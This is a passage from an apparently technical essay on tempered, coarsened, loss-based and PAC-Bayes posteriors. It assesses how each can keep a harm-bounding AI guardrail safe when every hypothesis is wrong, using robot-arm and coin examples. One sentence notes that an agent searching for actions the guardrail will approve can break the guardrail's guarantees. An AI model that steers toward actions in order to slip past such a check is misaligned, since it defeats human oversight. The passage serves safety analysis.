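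A better noise model would also improve the harm estimates. Suppose harm occurs when $Y$ is more than 0.5 above the regression line. At a noisy point the true probability of harm is 1.3 percent, but under the best constant-noise hypothesis it is 0.08 percent, so even a posterior that had fully recovered would understate the risk by a factor of about 16.

But the statistician has to know what to repair. Grünwald and Langford answer that modellers often have no idea what process generates the noise, and that even those who know the noise varies may be unable to include every way it could depend on the inputs. A partial repair can also give false confidence. With one standard prior for regression coefficients, ordinary Bayes worked quite well on the original mix of points but failed badly when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of easy points. Their remedy, SafeBayes, keeps the noise model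 and gives the data less weight.

A more flexible noise model can make a worse classifier the best approximation. Suppose the learner in the classification problem can recognise hard examples and allows a different error rate on them. A bad classifier that never errs on easy examples and errs half the time on hard ones has an expected log loss of 0.6 bits. The good classifier errs 20 percent of the time on both, so its log loss stays at 0.72 bits. With finitely many bad classifiers, the posterior now concentrates on them, as predicted in the remark. If $c_0$ labels a hard example harmful, the real risk is 80 percent, but the harm bound settles near 50 percent.

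## Tempered posteriors and how far they repair the harm bound

In the regression and classification examples, lucky rivals gained weight on the best approximation too quickly. A better noise model is one remedy. Another keeps the hypotheses as they are and makes each observation count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')^{\eta}}$$

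With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner keeps its prior. In the first robot arm example, one dropped crate raised the weight on High (three dropped crates in ten) from 0.2 to 0.43. With a learning rate of one half, the same crate raises it to 0.30.

### Restoring the supermartingale

Bengio and colleagues do not consider tempering, but their proof of Proposition 4.2 carries over to it with one change. The following derivation adapts that proof and does not appear in Bengio and colleagues' paper. Let the data come from a distribution $p_0$ outside the class, let $h^*$ be the best approximation, and let $W_t$ be the inverse of its tempered weight:

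$$W_t = \frac{1}{P_\eta(h^* \mid Z_{1:t})} = \sum_j \frac{P(j)}{P(h^*)} \prod_{s \le t} \left(\frac{p_j(Z_s)}{p_{h^*}(Z_s)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The original proof needed the true hypothesis so that two copies of its density would cancel. Here it is enough that each factor in the product averages at most one under the real process:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim p_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_j(Z)}{p_{h^*}(Z)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

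Then no term of the sum rises on average, so $W_t$ is a supermartingale again. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the tempered weight of $h^*$ ever falls below $\delta P(h^*)$ is at most $\delta$. So if the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(h^*)$, the best approximation $h^*$ stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

At $\eta = 1$ this condition rules out hypercompression, and a smaller $\eta$ makes it easier to satisfy. At $\eta = 0$ the expectation is one, and its slope is the divergence of $h^*$ minus the divergence of the rival, which is negative if the rival fits worse. If the expectation is finite for some positive $\eta$, it therefore falls below one as $\eta$ increases from zero. Because it is also convex in $\eta$, every learning rate up to the point where it crosses one again is acceptable. In a finite class with a single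 best approximation, the smallest of these crossing points works for all rivals. In an infinite class the crossing points can be arbitrarily close to zero, and then there may be no positive rate that works for all rivals.

For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, the expectation is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac74\right)^{\eta} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\eta},$$

which is 1.125 at $\eta = 1$ and falls to 1 at $\eta$ near 0.34. In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, with the assumed error rate fixed at 0.1, the crossing point is about 0.245 for every bad classifier. At any lower positive rate, the expected odds of all the bad classifiers combined shrink with each example, and the posterior concentrates on the good classifier instead of drifting away from it.

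Wu and Martin give an equivalent explanation of why this works, taken from Grünwald and van Ommen. They multiply the real density $p_0$ by $(p_j/p_{h^*})^\eta$ for each hypothesis $j$. If the results integrate to at most one, they form a new model in which $h^*$ has the real density, and the ordinary posterior for the new model is the tempered posterior for the old one. Writing this model down requires knowing $p_0$, but its existence explains why the tempered posterior behaves as if the original class contained the real density.

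A learning rate below one also simplifies the theory when the class contains the truth. The expectation is then strictly below one for every wrong hypothesis, so even a very large number of distant hypotheses cannot keep their combined weight. Wu and Martin credit Walker and Hjort with a 2001 proof that any $\eta < 1$ gives consistency with only a condition on the prior near the truth. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang extended this kind of result to rates of convergence in 2019. Tempering removes the need for the statistical test in Schwartz's theorem, but not for the condition on the prior. It also does not fix the stop-button example, because a hypothesis that gave zero probability to an observed outcome still has zero likelihood after tempering.

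Tempering also fails when two hypotheses are exactly tied. For a fair coin with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, the slope at $\eta = 0$ is zero, so the expectation exceeds one for every positive $\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.001, tails must lead by 63 before the cautious hypothesis leaves the plausible set, compared with seven without tempering. This takes roughly a hundred times as many tosses, but the chance that the bound is too low still approaches one half.

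Data that depend on the agent's actions cause a more practical difficulty, because the condition must then hold for each new observation, given all the earlier ones. Suppose the arm drops 5 percent of crates when its motor is cold and 35 percent when it is warm. If the two states alternate at random, High fits slightly better than Low (one crate in ten). But during a long run of cold lifts, Low fits better, and no positive learning rate satisfies the condition for High. If the two hypotheses start with equal prior weights and $\eta = 0.13$, High drops out of the plausible set after about 290 cold lifts on average. When the motor then warms up, the guardrail reports a 10 percent risk of a drop, but the real risk is 35 percent.

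### A bound on what the best approximation predicts

The restored argument ends with

$$f_t(h^*) \le \max_{i \in \text{plausible set}} f_t(h_i),$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of harm. The left-hand side is the harm that the best approximation predicts, and the original theorem had the true harm there.

This guarantee is useful if the best approximation overstates the danger. Suppose the arm drops one crate in five, so that High is the best approximation and its estimate of 30 percent is safe. Under ordinary Bayes, High's odds have a 53 percent chance of falling at some point to a hundredth of their starting value. The crossing point here is about 0.133, so with $\eta = 0.13$ the chance of such a fall is at most 1 percent.

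On the fair coin, the same guarantee protects the 0.4 hypothesis, which understates the danger. With even prior weights and a threshold of 0.001, ordinary Bayes has about a 9 percent chance of dropping this hypothesis from the plausible set at some point, and $\eta = 0.34$ reduces this to at most 0.2 percent. But dropping it would be safe, because the bound would then be 70 percent. The operator needs the 0.7 hypothesis to stay, and tempering only delays its removal. The log odds against it grow by 0.023 per toss instead of 0.067, so it drops out after about 304 tosses on average instead of 104. The bound then falls to 40 percent, below the true 50 percent.

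At $\eta = 0.34$, the tempered learner assigns exactly the same weights as an ordinary learner comparing biases of 0.5 and about 0.605. The ordinary learner's class contains the true bias, 0.5. But the guardrail still takes its harm estimates from the original hypotheses, and the one corresponding to 0.5 assigns heads a probability of only 0.4.

A wrong variance gives a similar result. The earlier normal model of the arm's sideways swings assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4. Wu and Martin use this kind of model as a toy example and note that the ideal learning rate is the assumed variance divided by the true one, which here is one quarter. That rate raises the coverage of the 95 percent credible interval from 67 percent to 95. It is also the largest rate at which the supermartingale argument works, whatever the rival's mean. But the best approximation still has a variance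 of 1 and gives a 0.13 percent chance of injury, when the true chance is 6.7 percent. The hypothesis with a mean of 1.5, which gives the right chance of injury, still leaves the plausible set, though tempering delays this from six observations to about 25.

One could also temper the predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) points to Wu and Martin's (2021) "twice-tempered" forecast, which raises each hypothesis's predictive density to the same power. With a power of one quarter, a normal distribution with variance 1 becomes, after rescaling, one with variance 4, which gives the correct 6.7 percent. But tempering a yes-or-no forecast always moves it toward one half, even when the other direction would be safer. For the coin at $\eta = 0.34$, the 0.4 hypothesis moves up to 0.47, which is still too low. The 0.7 hypothesis moves down to 0.57,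 so a guardrail using these forecasts could become less cautious.

### SafeBayes

The largest acceptable learning rate depends on the unknown $p_0$, so a user has to estimate that rate or choose a very small one. Grünwald proposed the SafeBayes algorithm in 2012 to estimate the rate, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* tests the algorithm on the regression data described earlier.

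The user lists candidate rates. Grünwald and van Ommen tried $1$, $2^{-1/3}$, $2^{-2/3}$ and so on down to $1/256$. For each candidate, the algorithm goes through the data in order. Before each observation it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, and then it adds up the average log loss of the hypotheses in that posterior on the new observation:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_\eta(\cdot \mid Z_{1:i-1})}\big[-\log p_h(Z_i)\big].$$

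A more orthodox Bayesian would score the averaged prediction instead of averaging the scores of the individual hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen report that scoring the averaged prediction tends to select a rate close to one and does not improve predictions. The two scores differ most under hypercompression. SafeBayes averages the losses of the individual hypotheses, regardless of how well their combined prediction does, so it favours a rate at which the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that predict well individually.

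SafeBayes worked well on these data. It needed about twice as many observations in the misspecified experiment as in the correctly specified one to reach the same squared-error risk. That is about what a good method should need, because half the observations in the misspecified experiment are identical and carry little information. SafeBayes quickly settled on the right four measurements, and increasing the number of candidate measurements from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In the version with polynomial curves, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 after 100 observations. Grünwald and van Ommen tried four variants of the algorithm. One was uncompetitive, and none of the other three was clearly best.

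A convergence theorem also shows that the average of the successive tempered posteriors, with the rate that SafeBayes selects, concentrates on the best approximation. The theorem requires a prior with enough weight near that approximation and a finite limit on the ratio of any two hypotheses' densities. Regression with normal noise violates the limit on density ratios, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen think it very likely that a better proof could drop this requirement.

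In the experiment, SafeBayes repaired average prediction error. Even if it fully recovered the best constant-noise hypothesis, the risk at the noisy points would still be understated by a factor of about 16. On the fair coin, SafeBayes would tend not to temper at all. Learning rates score better when they move weight quickly to the best approximation, and averaged over long runs of fair tosses, the total loss is lower at $\eta = 1$ than at $\eta = 0.34$. The cautious 0.7 hypothesis would then leave the plausible set about as early as it does under ordinary Bayes.

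### Other ways to choose the learning rate

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods for choosing $\eta$. Holmes and Walker's 2017 method sets $\eta$ so that the tempered update's expected information gain equals that of an ordinary update if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by reweighting the data. Syring and Martin's method repeatedly resamples the observed data and adjusts $\eta$ until 95 percent of the resulting 95 percent credible regions contain the original estimate.

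In the toy example with the wrong variance, all four methods did well under mild misspecification. As the misspecification grew, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method but stayed near 95 percent for the other two. Wu and Martin then simulated regressions in which the noise depended on one of the measurements, with 1,000 datasets for each of three sample sizes and three degrees of misspecification. Only Syring and Martin's method still had the intended coverage in the more severe cases. The accuracy of the estimates hardly depended on the method. With heavy-tailed noise that did not depend on the measurements, the methods differed much less.

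Wu and Martin tested the methods on a logistic regression whose curve had the wrong shape, which they used to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice. Coverage was poor for every method when the shape was badly wrong, and even in the mildest case it worsened as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Adjusting the learning rate can widen an interval, but it does not move its centre. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) prove this in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters: for any fixed $\eta$, the mean of the tempered posterior has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate.

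As Jewson notes, a single rate often cannot give every parameter the right spread either. Tempering divides the posterior covariance by $\eta$, which can reproduce the sandwich covariance described earlier only if $\Lambda$ is a multiple of $V$. Otherwise, a rate that suits one parameter leaves the interval for another too narrow or too wide. If the interval is too narrow for a parameter that affects harm, a guardrail could still discard a dangerous value.

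The methods also give different rates as data accumulate. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) applied five methods to simulated regressions with up to 5,000 observations. SafeBayes settled near a constant rate. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the averaged prediction on left-out data, gave rates that shrank roughly as $1/n$ when the model omitted a relevant measurement. When the model was correct, about half of the rates it gave in large samples were effectively infinite. An infinite rate keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis, which is the least cautious setting for a guardrail. On wage data for 28,155 American men, SafeBayes nearly always gave a rate close to one for all three models tested, including two that left out a term Ray and colleagues thought belonged in the model.

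### Prediction

Recent evidence suggests that tempering seldom matters for forecasts once there is enough data. McLatchie and colleagues prove that if the posterior concentrates, all learning rates in any fixed range above zero come to give practically the same forecasts, whether or not the model is correct. They simulated estimating a normal mean with rates from 0.01 to 100 and found that accuracy barely changed over much of that range, even with moderate samples. Picking the best rate by its predictions is then ill-defined, which may explain why Bayesian cross-validation gives erratic results.

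The rate can still affect forecasts in small samples, as McLatchie and colleagues found in a simulation of yes-or-no outcomes with 100 observations. Their theorem is compatible with the success of SafeBayes because that success came at sample sizes where the ordinary posterior had not yet concentrated. They add that tempering cannot correct forecast miscalibration caused by a wrong model, since all the rates lead to the same best approximation.

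Prediction can also improve when tempering gives the data more weight instead of less. *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares an ordinary posterior with one at a "temperature" of 0.24. Most of the model's outputs barely changed, but the ordinary posterior underfitted an expansion coefficient that the tempered one fitted much better. The improvement apparently came from the extra weight on the data, which in a guardrail would remove cautious hypotheses sooner.

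### Coarsened posteriors

A fixed learning rate delays the loss of the cautious hypothesis, but a rate that shrinks as data arrive can prevent it. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior has this property. Ordinary Bayes asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. Miller and Dunson reason that a model known to be approximate should only have to produce data close to those observed. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures closeness, and the tolerance has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\kappa$, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

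$$\eta_n = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n}.$$

(Miller and Dunson write $\alpha$ for $\kappa$.) The $n$ observations then count as $n\kappa/(\kappa+n)$, which never reaches $\kappa$. For a finite class and independent data, the law of large numbers implies that the weight of each hypothesis settles at

$$\frac{P(h)\,e^{-\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \| h)}}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,e^{-\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \| h')}}.$$

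For the fair coin, $\kappa = 40$ gives an average tolerance of 0.025, slightly more than the 0.4 hypothesis's divergence of 0.020. The weight of the 0.7 hypothesis settles at about 6.5 percent. An unusual run of tails can temporarily push it out of the plausible set, but the long-run bound is a safe 70 percent. If the coin's true bias is 0.4, the odds against 0.7 settle at about 2,170 to 1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 drops that hypothesis and gives the correct bound of 40 percent. Coarsening also resolves the tie between 0.25 and 0.75, because both weights return to one half and the bound settles at 75 percent.

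In these examples coarsening bounds the real harm if some hypothesis fits nearly as well as the best approximation and does not understate the harm. The truth need not be in the class. With even prior weights and the same threshold, "nearly as well" means that the hypothesis's divergence exceeds the best approximation's by at most about $6.9/\kappa$. The user must choose $\kappa$, and so this tolerance, without knowing how wrong the model is. On the fair coin, any $\kappa$ above about 103 excludes the cautious hypothesis in the long run. If the arm drops half its crates, no value of $\kappa$ helps, because Low and High both understate the harm.

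This tempering also stops the posterior from becoming more certain past a fixed point. Suppose Low is exactly right, with its original prior weight of 0.8. Under ordinary Bayes, High leaves the plausible set after about 50 crates. With $\kappa = 40$, the odds against High settle at about 420 to 1, which is not enough to exclude it, so a guardrail with a 20 percent limit never allows a lift. The problem remains even if the hypotheses include every possible bias. For a fair coin with a uniform prior and $\kappa = 40$, the 95 percent credible interval stays at about 0.35 to 0.65. Ray and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that for a group of standard models, a power that shrinks as $1/n$ leaves the posterior spread out however much data arrives, even if the model is correct.

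When harms are rare, the data barely change the tempered posterior. In the earlier example, the arm swings out of its cage either once in a thousand lifts or once in a hundred thousand. With $\kappa = 40$, a million lifts without a swing would lower the odds of the more dangerous hypothesis by only about 4 percent. Unless its prior weight was already close to the threshold, that hypothesis stays in the plausible set, and a guardrail with a limit below one in a thousand never approves a lift.

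## Loss-based posteriors and bounds that need no true hypothesis

Tempering and coarsening change how much the data count, but they still score each hypothesis by its log loss. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argue that an analyst may use any loss function that suits the question. The resulting posterior has a definite meaning even if no hypothesis is true.

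### Bayes' rule as a minimization

Bissiri and colleagues treat the choice of a posterior as a decision with two costs. A distribution $q$ over the hypotheses should have a low expected loss on the data, and it should stay close to the prior. If $\ell(h, D)$ is the loss of hypothesis $h$ on data $D$, the best choice is

$$\hat q = \arg\min_q \Big\{ \sum_h q(h)\,\ell(h,D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P) \Big\}.$$

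To find the minimum, write out the divergence and combine the two sums:

$$\sum_h q(h)\,\ell(h,D) + \sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{P(h)} = \sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{P(h)\,e^{-\ell(h,D)}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat q) - \log Z,$$

where

$$\hat q(h) = \frac{P(h)\,e^{-\ell(h,D)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{h'} P(h')\,e^{-\ell(h',D)}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q = \hat q$, so the minimum is at $\hat q$. Statisticians call this distribution a generalized or Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $e^{-\ell(h,D)}$ is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

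The robot arm's first dropped crate shows how expected loss and divergence from the prior add up. The log loss was 2.30 for Low (one dropped crate in ten) and 1.20 for High (three in ten). Keeping the prior weights of 0.8 on Low and 0.2 on High gives a total of 2.08, all of it expected loss. Moving all the weight to High cuts the expected loss to 1.20 but adds a divergence of 1.61, for a total of 2.81. The Bayesian weights of 0.57 on Low and 0.43 on High give the lowest total, 1.97.

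Bissiri and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence because of a coherence requirement. A learner should reach the same posterior whether it processes two batches of data together or one after the other. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only this one meets the requirement.

Their framework also gives the prior a meaning when every hypothesis is false. The target of learning is the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss under the real process, and the prior expresses beliefs about which hypothesis that is. This target can exist whether or not the class contains the truth, and it need not involve a probability model. With the loss $|\theta - x|$, for example, the learner estimates the median of an unknown distribution without modelling the rest of it.

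Jewson adds that the posterior is valid only for someone who agrees that the two costs measure the right things. The framework also does not guarantee that the posterior's spread is meaningful. Doubling the loss leaves the target unchanged but narrows the posterior, so the analyst has to choose a scale for the loss, which is the same problem as choosing a learning rate.

The new interpretation cannot improve the harm bound without a different loss. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, where heads counts as harm, the log loss gives the same weights as before, so the bound still falls to 40 percent.

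### Robust losses and rare harms

Many of the alternatives in Jewson's review aim to make the posterior less sensitive to outliers. One popular choice comes from the β-divergence, also known as the density power divergence. For a number $\beta > 0$ and a single observation $x$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta(h,x) = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\sum_z p_h(z)^{1+\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,p_h(x)^{\beta},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. As $\beta$ approaches zero, differences in this loss between hypotheses approach differences in log loss. For any fixed $\beta$, however, an outcome that a hypothesis considered impossible adds only a finite penalty, whereas the log loss would be infinite. If the class contains the truth, the true hypothesis still has the smallest expected loss.

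Jewson also lists the γ-divergence, the Hellinger distance and total variation. The last two require an estimate of the data's density, which is practical only in low dimensions. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the data with simulations from the model, so it works even when nobody can compute the model's likelihood.

These losses are risky for a guardrail because a rare accident looks like an outlier. Suppose again that the arm swings out of its cage once in a thousand lifts, and a rival hypothesis puts the rate at one in a hundred thousand. Under the log loss, one swing multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 100. Under the β-loss with $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by 1.06. Raising those odds by a factor of 1,000 takes about 1,900 lifts on average under the log loss and about 190,000 under the β-loss, and the arm would swing out roughly 190 times in 190,000 lifts.

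The same β-loss slows learning about common events much less than learning about swings. If Low is true, separating it from High takes 1.8 times as many crates as under the log loss. Multiplying the β-loss by 100 would restore the speed of learning about swings, but ordinary crates would then count about 56 times as much as under Bayes' rule.

When the model is misspecified, a robust loss can also change which hypothesis has the lowest loss. Suppose the arm's sideways swings have mean 0, with variance 1 in 99 percent of lifts and variance 100 in the other 1 percent, when a joint slips. A swing of more than 3 units to the right injures someone, which happens in 0.52 percent of lifts. If the class contains only normal distributions with mean 0, the log loss is lowest at a variance of 1.99, which gives a risk of 1.7 percent, an overestimate that errs on the side of safety. The β-loss with $\beta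 = 0.5$ is lowest at a variance of about 1.01, which describes the ordinary lifts well but gives a risk of 0.14 percent, less than a third of the true risk.

Jewson observes that outliers may be bad data, but may equally show that the model lacks a component. Discounting them is sensible if a sensor sometimes logs nonsense, but dangerous if the outliers appear because the joint really slips.

### Building the loss from harm

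An analyst can instead choose a loss that penalizes underestimating harm. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* notes that general Bayesian updating lets the goals of an analysis inform the update. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) forms a posterior over decisions by replacing the likelihood with the decision problem's loss.

In the fair-coin example, a hypothesis that gives heads probability $f$ has a loss of $2(1-f)^2$ when harm occurs and $f^2$ when it does not, so errors on harmful tosses count double. The expected loss is 0.44 for the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.335 for the 0.7 hypothesis. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.7, and the bound settles at 70 percent, which is safe because it exceeds the true 50 percent. With equal prior weights and a plausibility threshold of 0.001, Ville's inequality implies that the chance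 of 0.7 ever leaving the plausible set is at most 0.2 percent.

This loss keeps the bound safe in the long run for every true bias up to 0.7. The posterior moves to 0.4 only if the true bias is below about 0.379, where 40 percent is high enough. The guardrail becomes somewhat more cautious in return, because the posterior moves to 0.7 even if the true bias is exactly 0.4.

Rare harms need a much larger penalty. With a penalty factor of 2, it would take about 2.3 million lifts for the true swing rate of one in a thousand to gain 1,000-fold in weight relative to its rival. A penalty factor of 1,000 reduces this to about 3,500 lifts, but the loss is then lowest for an estimate of 50 percent, which is 500 times the real risk. If the data contain no harm, this loss favours the lower estimate whatever the penalty factor. No loss can help if every hypothesis in the class understates the danger.

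### Scoring the averaged prediction

Gibbs posteriors average the losses of individual hypotheses. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) average the predictions first and score the result. With the log loss, their posterior is

$$Q_n = \arg\min_Q \Big\{ -\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_h Q(h)\,p_h(Z_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\},$$

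where $\lambda_n$ is a learning rate that grows roughly as $\sqrt n$ in their theory. SafeBayes scores hypotheses individually to avoid hypercompression, in which a mixture predicts better than any of its members. The predictively oriented posterior deliberately looks for such mixtures.

On the fair coin, this posterior settles at a weight of two thirds on 0.4 and one third on 0.7, because this mixture predicts heads with probability one half. Both hypotheses stay in the plausible set, so the bound is 70 percent. If the true bias is 0.4, the posterior eventually concentrates on 0.4 and the bound falls to the correct 40 percent. But with $\lambda_n = \sqrt n$, equal prior weights and a threshold of 0.001, the 0.7 hypothesis would stay in the set for about 340 million tosses.

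McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and with enough data, their posterior predicts strictly better than a Gibbs posterior with the same score whenever some mixture of hypotheses scores better than every individual hypothesis. If a mixture matches the real process exactly, the forecast probability of a fixed event, such as harm, converges to the true probability under mild further conditions. However, this result covers only the event's overall frequency, and if no mixture matches exactly, an error can remain no matter how much data arrives.

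A guardrail that takes the maximum over hypotheses can still set its bound too low or too high. McLatchie and colleagues explain that each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to the share of the data it describes best. A hypothesis needed for only one lift in 10,000 would get a weight of around 0.0001, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would ignore it. The bound can be too high when very different mixtures make the same predictions. Suppose the arm drops 20 percent of its crates, and the prior is uniform over all drop rates. Any distribution over rates with a mean of 20 percent gives the correct probability of dropping a single crate, so the posterior settles on the one closest to the prior. This leaves about 0.5 percent of the weight on rates above 90 percent. If the guardrail groups rates into tenths, it keeps that group and its bound stays near 100 percent.

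The predictively oriented posterior also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. One cannot generally compute the next posterior from the current one and a new observation, so the supermartingale proof, which updates the weights one observation at a time, does not apply. The posterior is also hard to compute. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation whose density a program can evaluate directly, so standard sampling methods can be used. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions.

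Martingale posteriors also start from prediction. The analyst replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation (Fong and Yiu, 2024, *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*). A program draws an observation from that prediction, updates the prediction and repeats until it has simulated a very large population. The values of the parameter of interest computed from many such populations form its posterior. The analyst doesn't have to name a true hypothesis, although Fong and Yiu's theory assumes that the data come from the model.

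Martingale posteriors can become overconfident in the same way as ordinary ones. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a simple curve relating success to distance in 5,988 golf putts. The ordinary and martingale posteriors both concentrated on a single curve, while the predictively oriented posterior stayed spread out. Their martingale posterior used the Bayesian bootstrap, which only reweights outcomes in the data. A guardrail that used it would assign zero probability to an accident that has never happened.

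### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory gives numerical limits on average loss without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Suppose a manufacturer has many candidate rules that use sensor readings to approve or reject a lift. In a protected test area, the arm performs every lift regardless of what the rules decide, so the records show which lifts were dangerous. A rule counts as causing harm on a recorded lift if the lift was dangerous and the rule would have approved it.

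The bound uses the following quantities:

- $n$ is the number of recorded lifts, which are independent draws from a distribution $\mathcal D$.
- $\ell(h,z)$ is the loss of rule $h$ on lift $z$, which must lie between 0 and 1. Here it is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.
- $\pi$ is a prior over the rules that the manufacturer fixes before seeing the data.
- $\rho$ is any distribution over the rules, and may depend on the data.
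- $\hat R(\rho)$ is the average loss on the recorded lifts for rules drawn from $\rho$, and $R(\rho)$ is their expected loss on a new lift from $\mathcal D$.
- $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails.
- $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is the divergence between two coins with biases $a$ and $b$.

In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer (2004) proves that for $n \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

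$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Maurer shows that for any single rule $h$, the expected value of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. The same bound holds after averaging over the prior $\pi$, so by Markov's inequality the prior average is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Moving from $\pi$ to any other distribution $\rho$ adds at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\|\pi)$ on the log scale, by the same identity that gave the Gibbs posterior. The proof does not assume a true hypothesis, and the bound holds however wrong the prior is, although a bad prior makes the divergence larger and the bound weaker.

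Suppose the chosen rules cause no harm in 10,000 recorded lifts, their distribution has a divergence of 5 nats from the prior, and $\delta = 0.01$. The right-hand side is $(5 + \ln 20{,}000)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00149. Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into a simple margin:

$$R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \sqrt{0.00149/2} \approx 0.027.$$

The average harm rate is therefore at most about 2.7 percent. This simplification makes the bound much looser than necessary when no errors have been observed. In that case $\hat R(\rho) = 0$, and the left-hand side of Maurer's bound is exactly $-\ln(1-R(\rho))$, which gives a limit of about 0.15 percent. Alquier (2021) points out in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that with no observed errors, the right inequality gives a margin that shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

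A small prior weight weakens this bound much less than it weakens the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues. If the manufacturer chooses one rule with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the divergence is 69.3 nats and the limit rises only to about 0.8 percent. With the same prior weight on the true hypothesis, the harm bound required a plausibility threshold below $8 \times 10^{-33}$.

When the class is very large, the divergence can still be too large relative to the amount of data for the bound to be useful. Alquier considers a small neural network with about a million weights, each equal to 1 or −1, which classifies 10,000 training images perfectly. With a uniform prior, the simple form of the bound puts its error rate below 13.58, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained upper bounds between 16 and 22 percent for networks that recognise handwritten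 digits, partly by searching for distributions over the weights that made the bound small. The actual error rate was about 3 percent.

The manufacturer could also apply the theorem to the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, treating each setting of the plausibility threshold as one rule. Choosing among 20 settings with a uniform prior adds a penalty of $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. If the chosen setting approves no dangerous lift among 10,000, its average failure rate is at most about 0.13 percent, even if the guardrail's hypotheses are all false.

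This certificate requires the test lifts to be independent draws from the same distribution as the lifts in use. A new warehouse can break this condition, and so can an agent that searches for profitable actions the guardrail will approve. Alquier describes extensions to dependent data and unbounded losses, which need other assumptions. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so an operator can check the result after each lift.

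The manufacturer must also be able to observe the harm. Certifying a rate of one in a million with the same $\delta$ and divergence would require about 19 million lifts under the rules with no harm. That might be feasible for dropped crates in a test area, but nobody can run such trials for a harm that must not happen even once.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies only to average harm, taken over situations and over the rules in $\rho$. Suppose one lift in 10,000 involves a cracked crate, and the chosen rule always approves it, causing an accident each time. The chance that no such crate appears in the 10,000 test lifts is 37 percent. The average harm rate is 0.01 percent, well below the certified 0.15 percent, but the next cracked crate will still cause an accident.

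## Hypothesis classes meant to leave nothing out

PAC-Bayes bounds hold even if no hypothesis in the class is true, but they limit only average harm. To limit the harm from a single action, a guardrail needs at least one hypothesis that predicts the danger. A common approach is to include so many hypotheses that the right one cannot be missing. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known class of this kind in 1964. It covers every pattern that a computer program can generate.

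### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, which can encode other kinds of data. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The chance that its output begins with a given sequence $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

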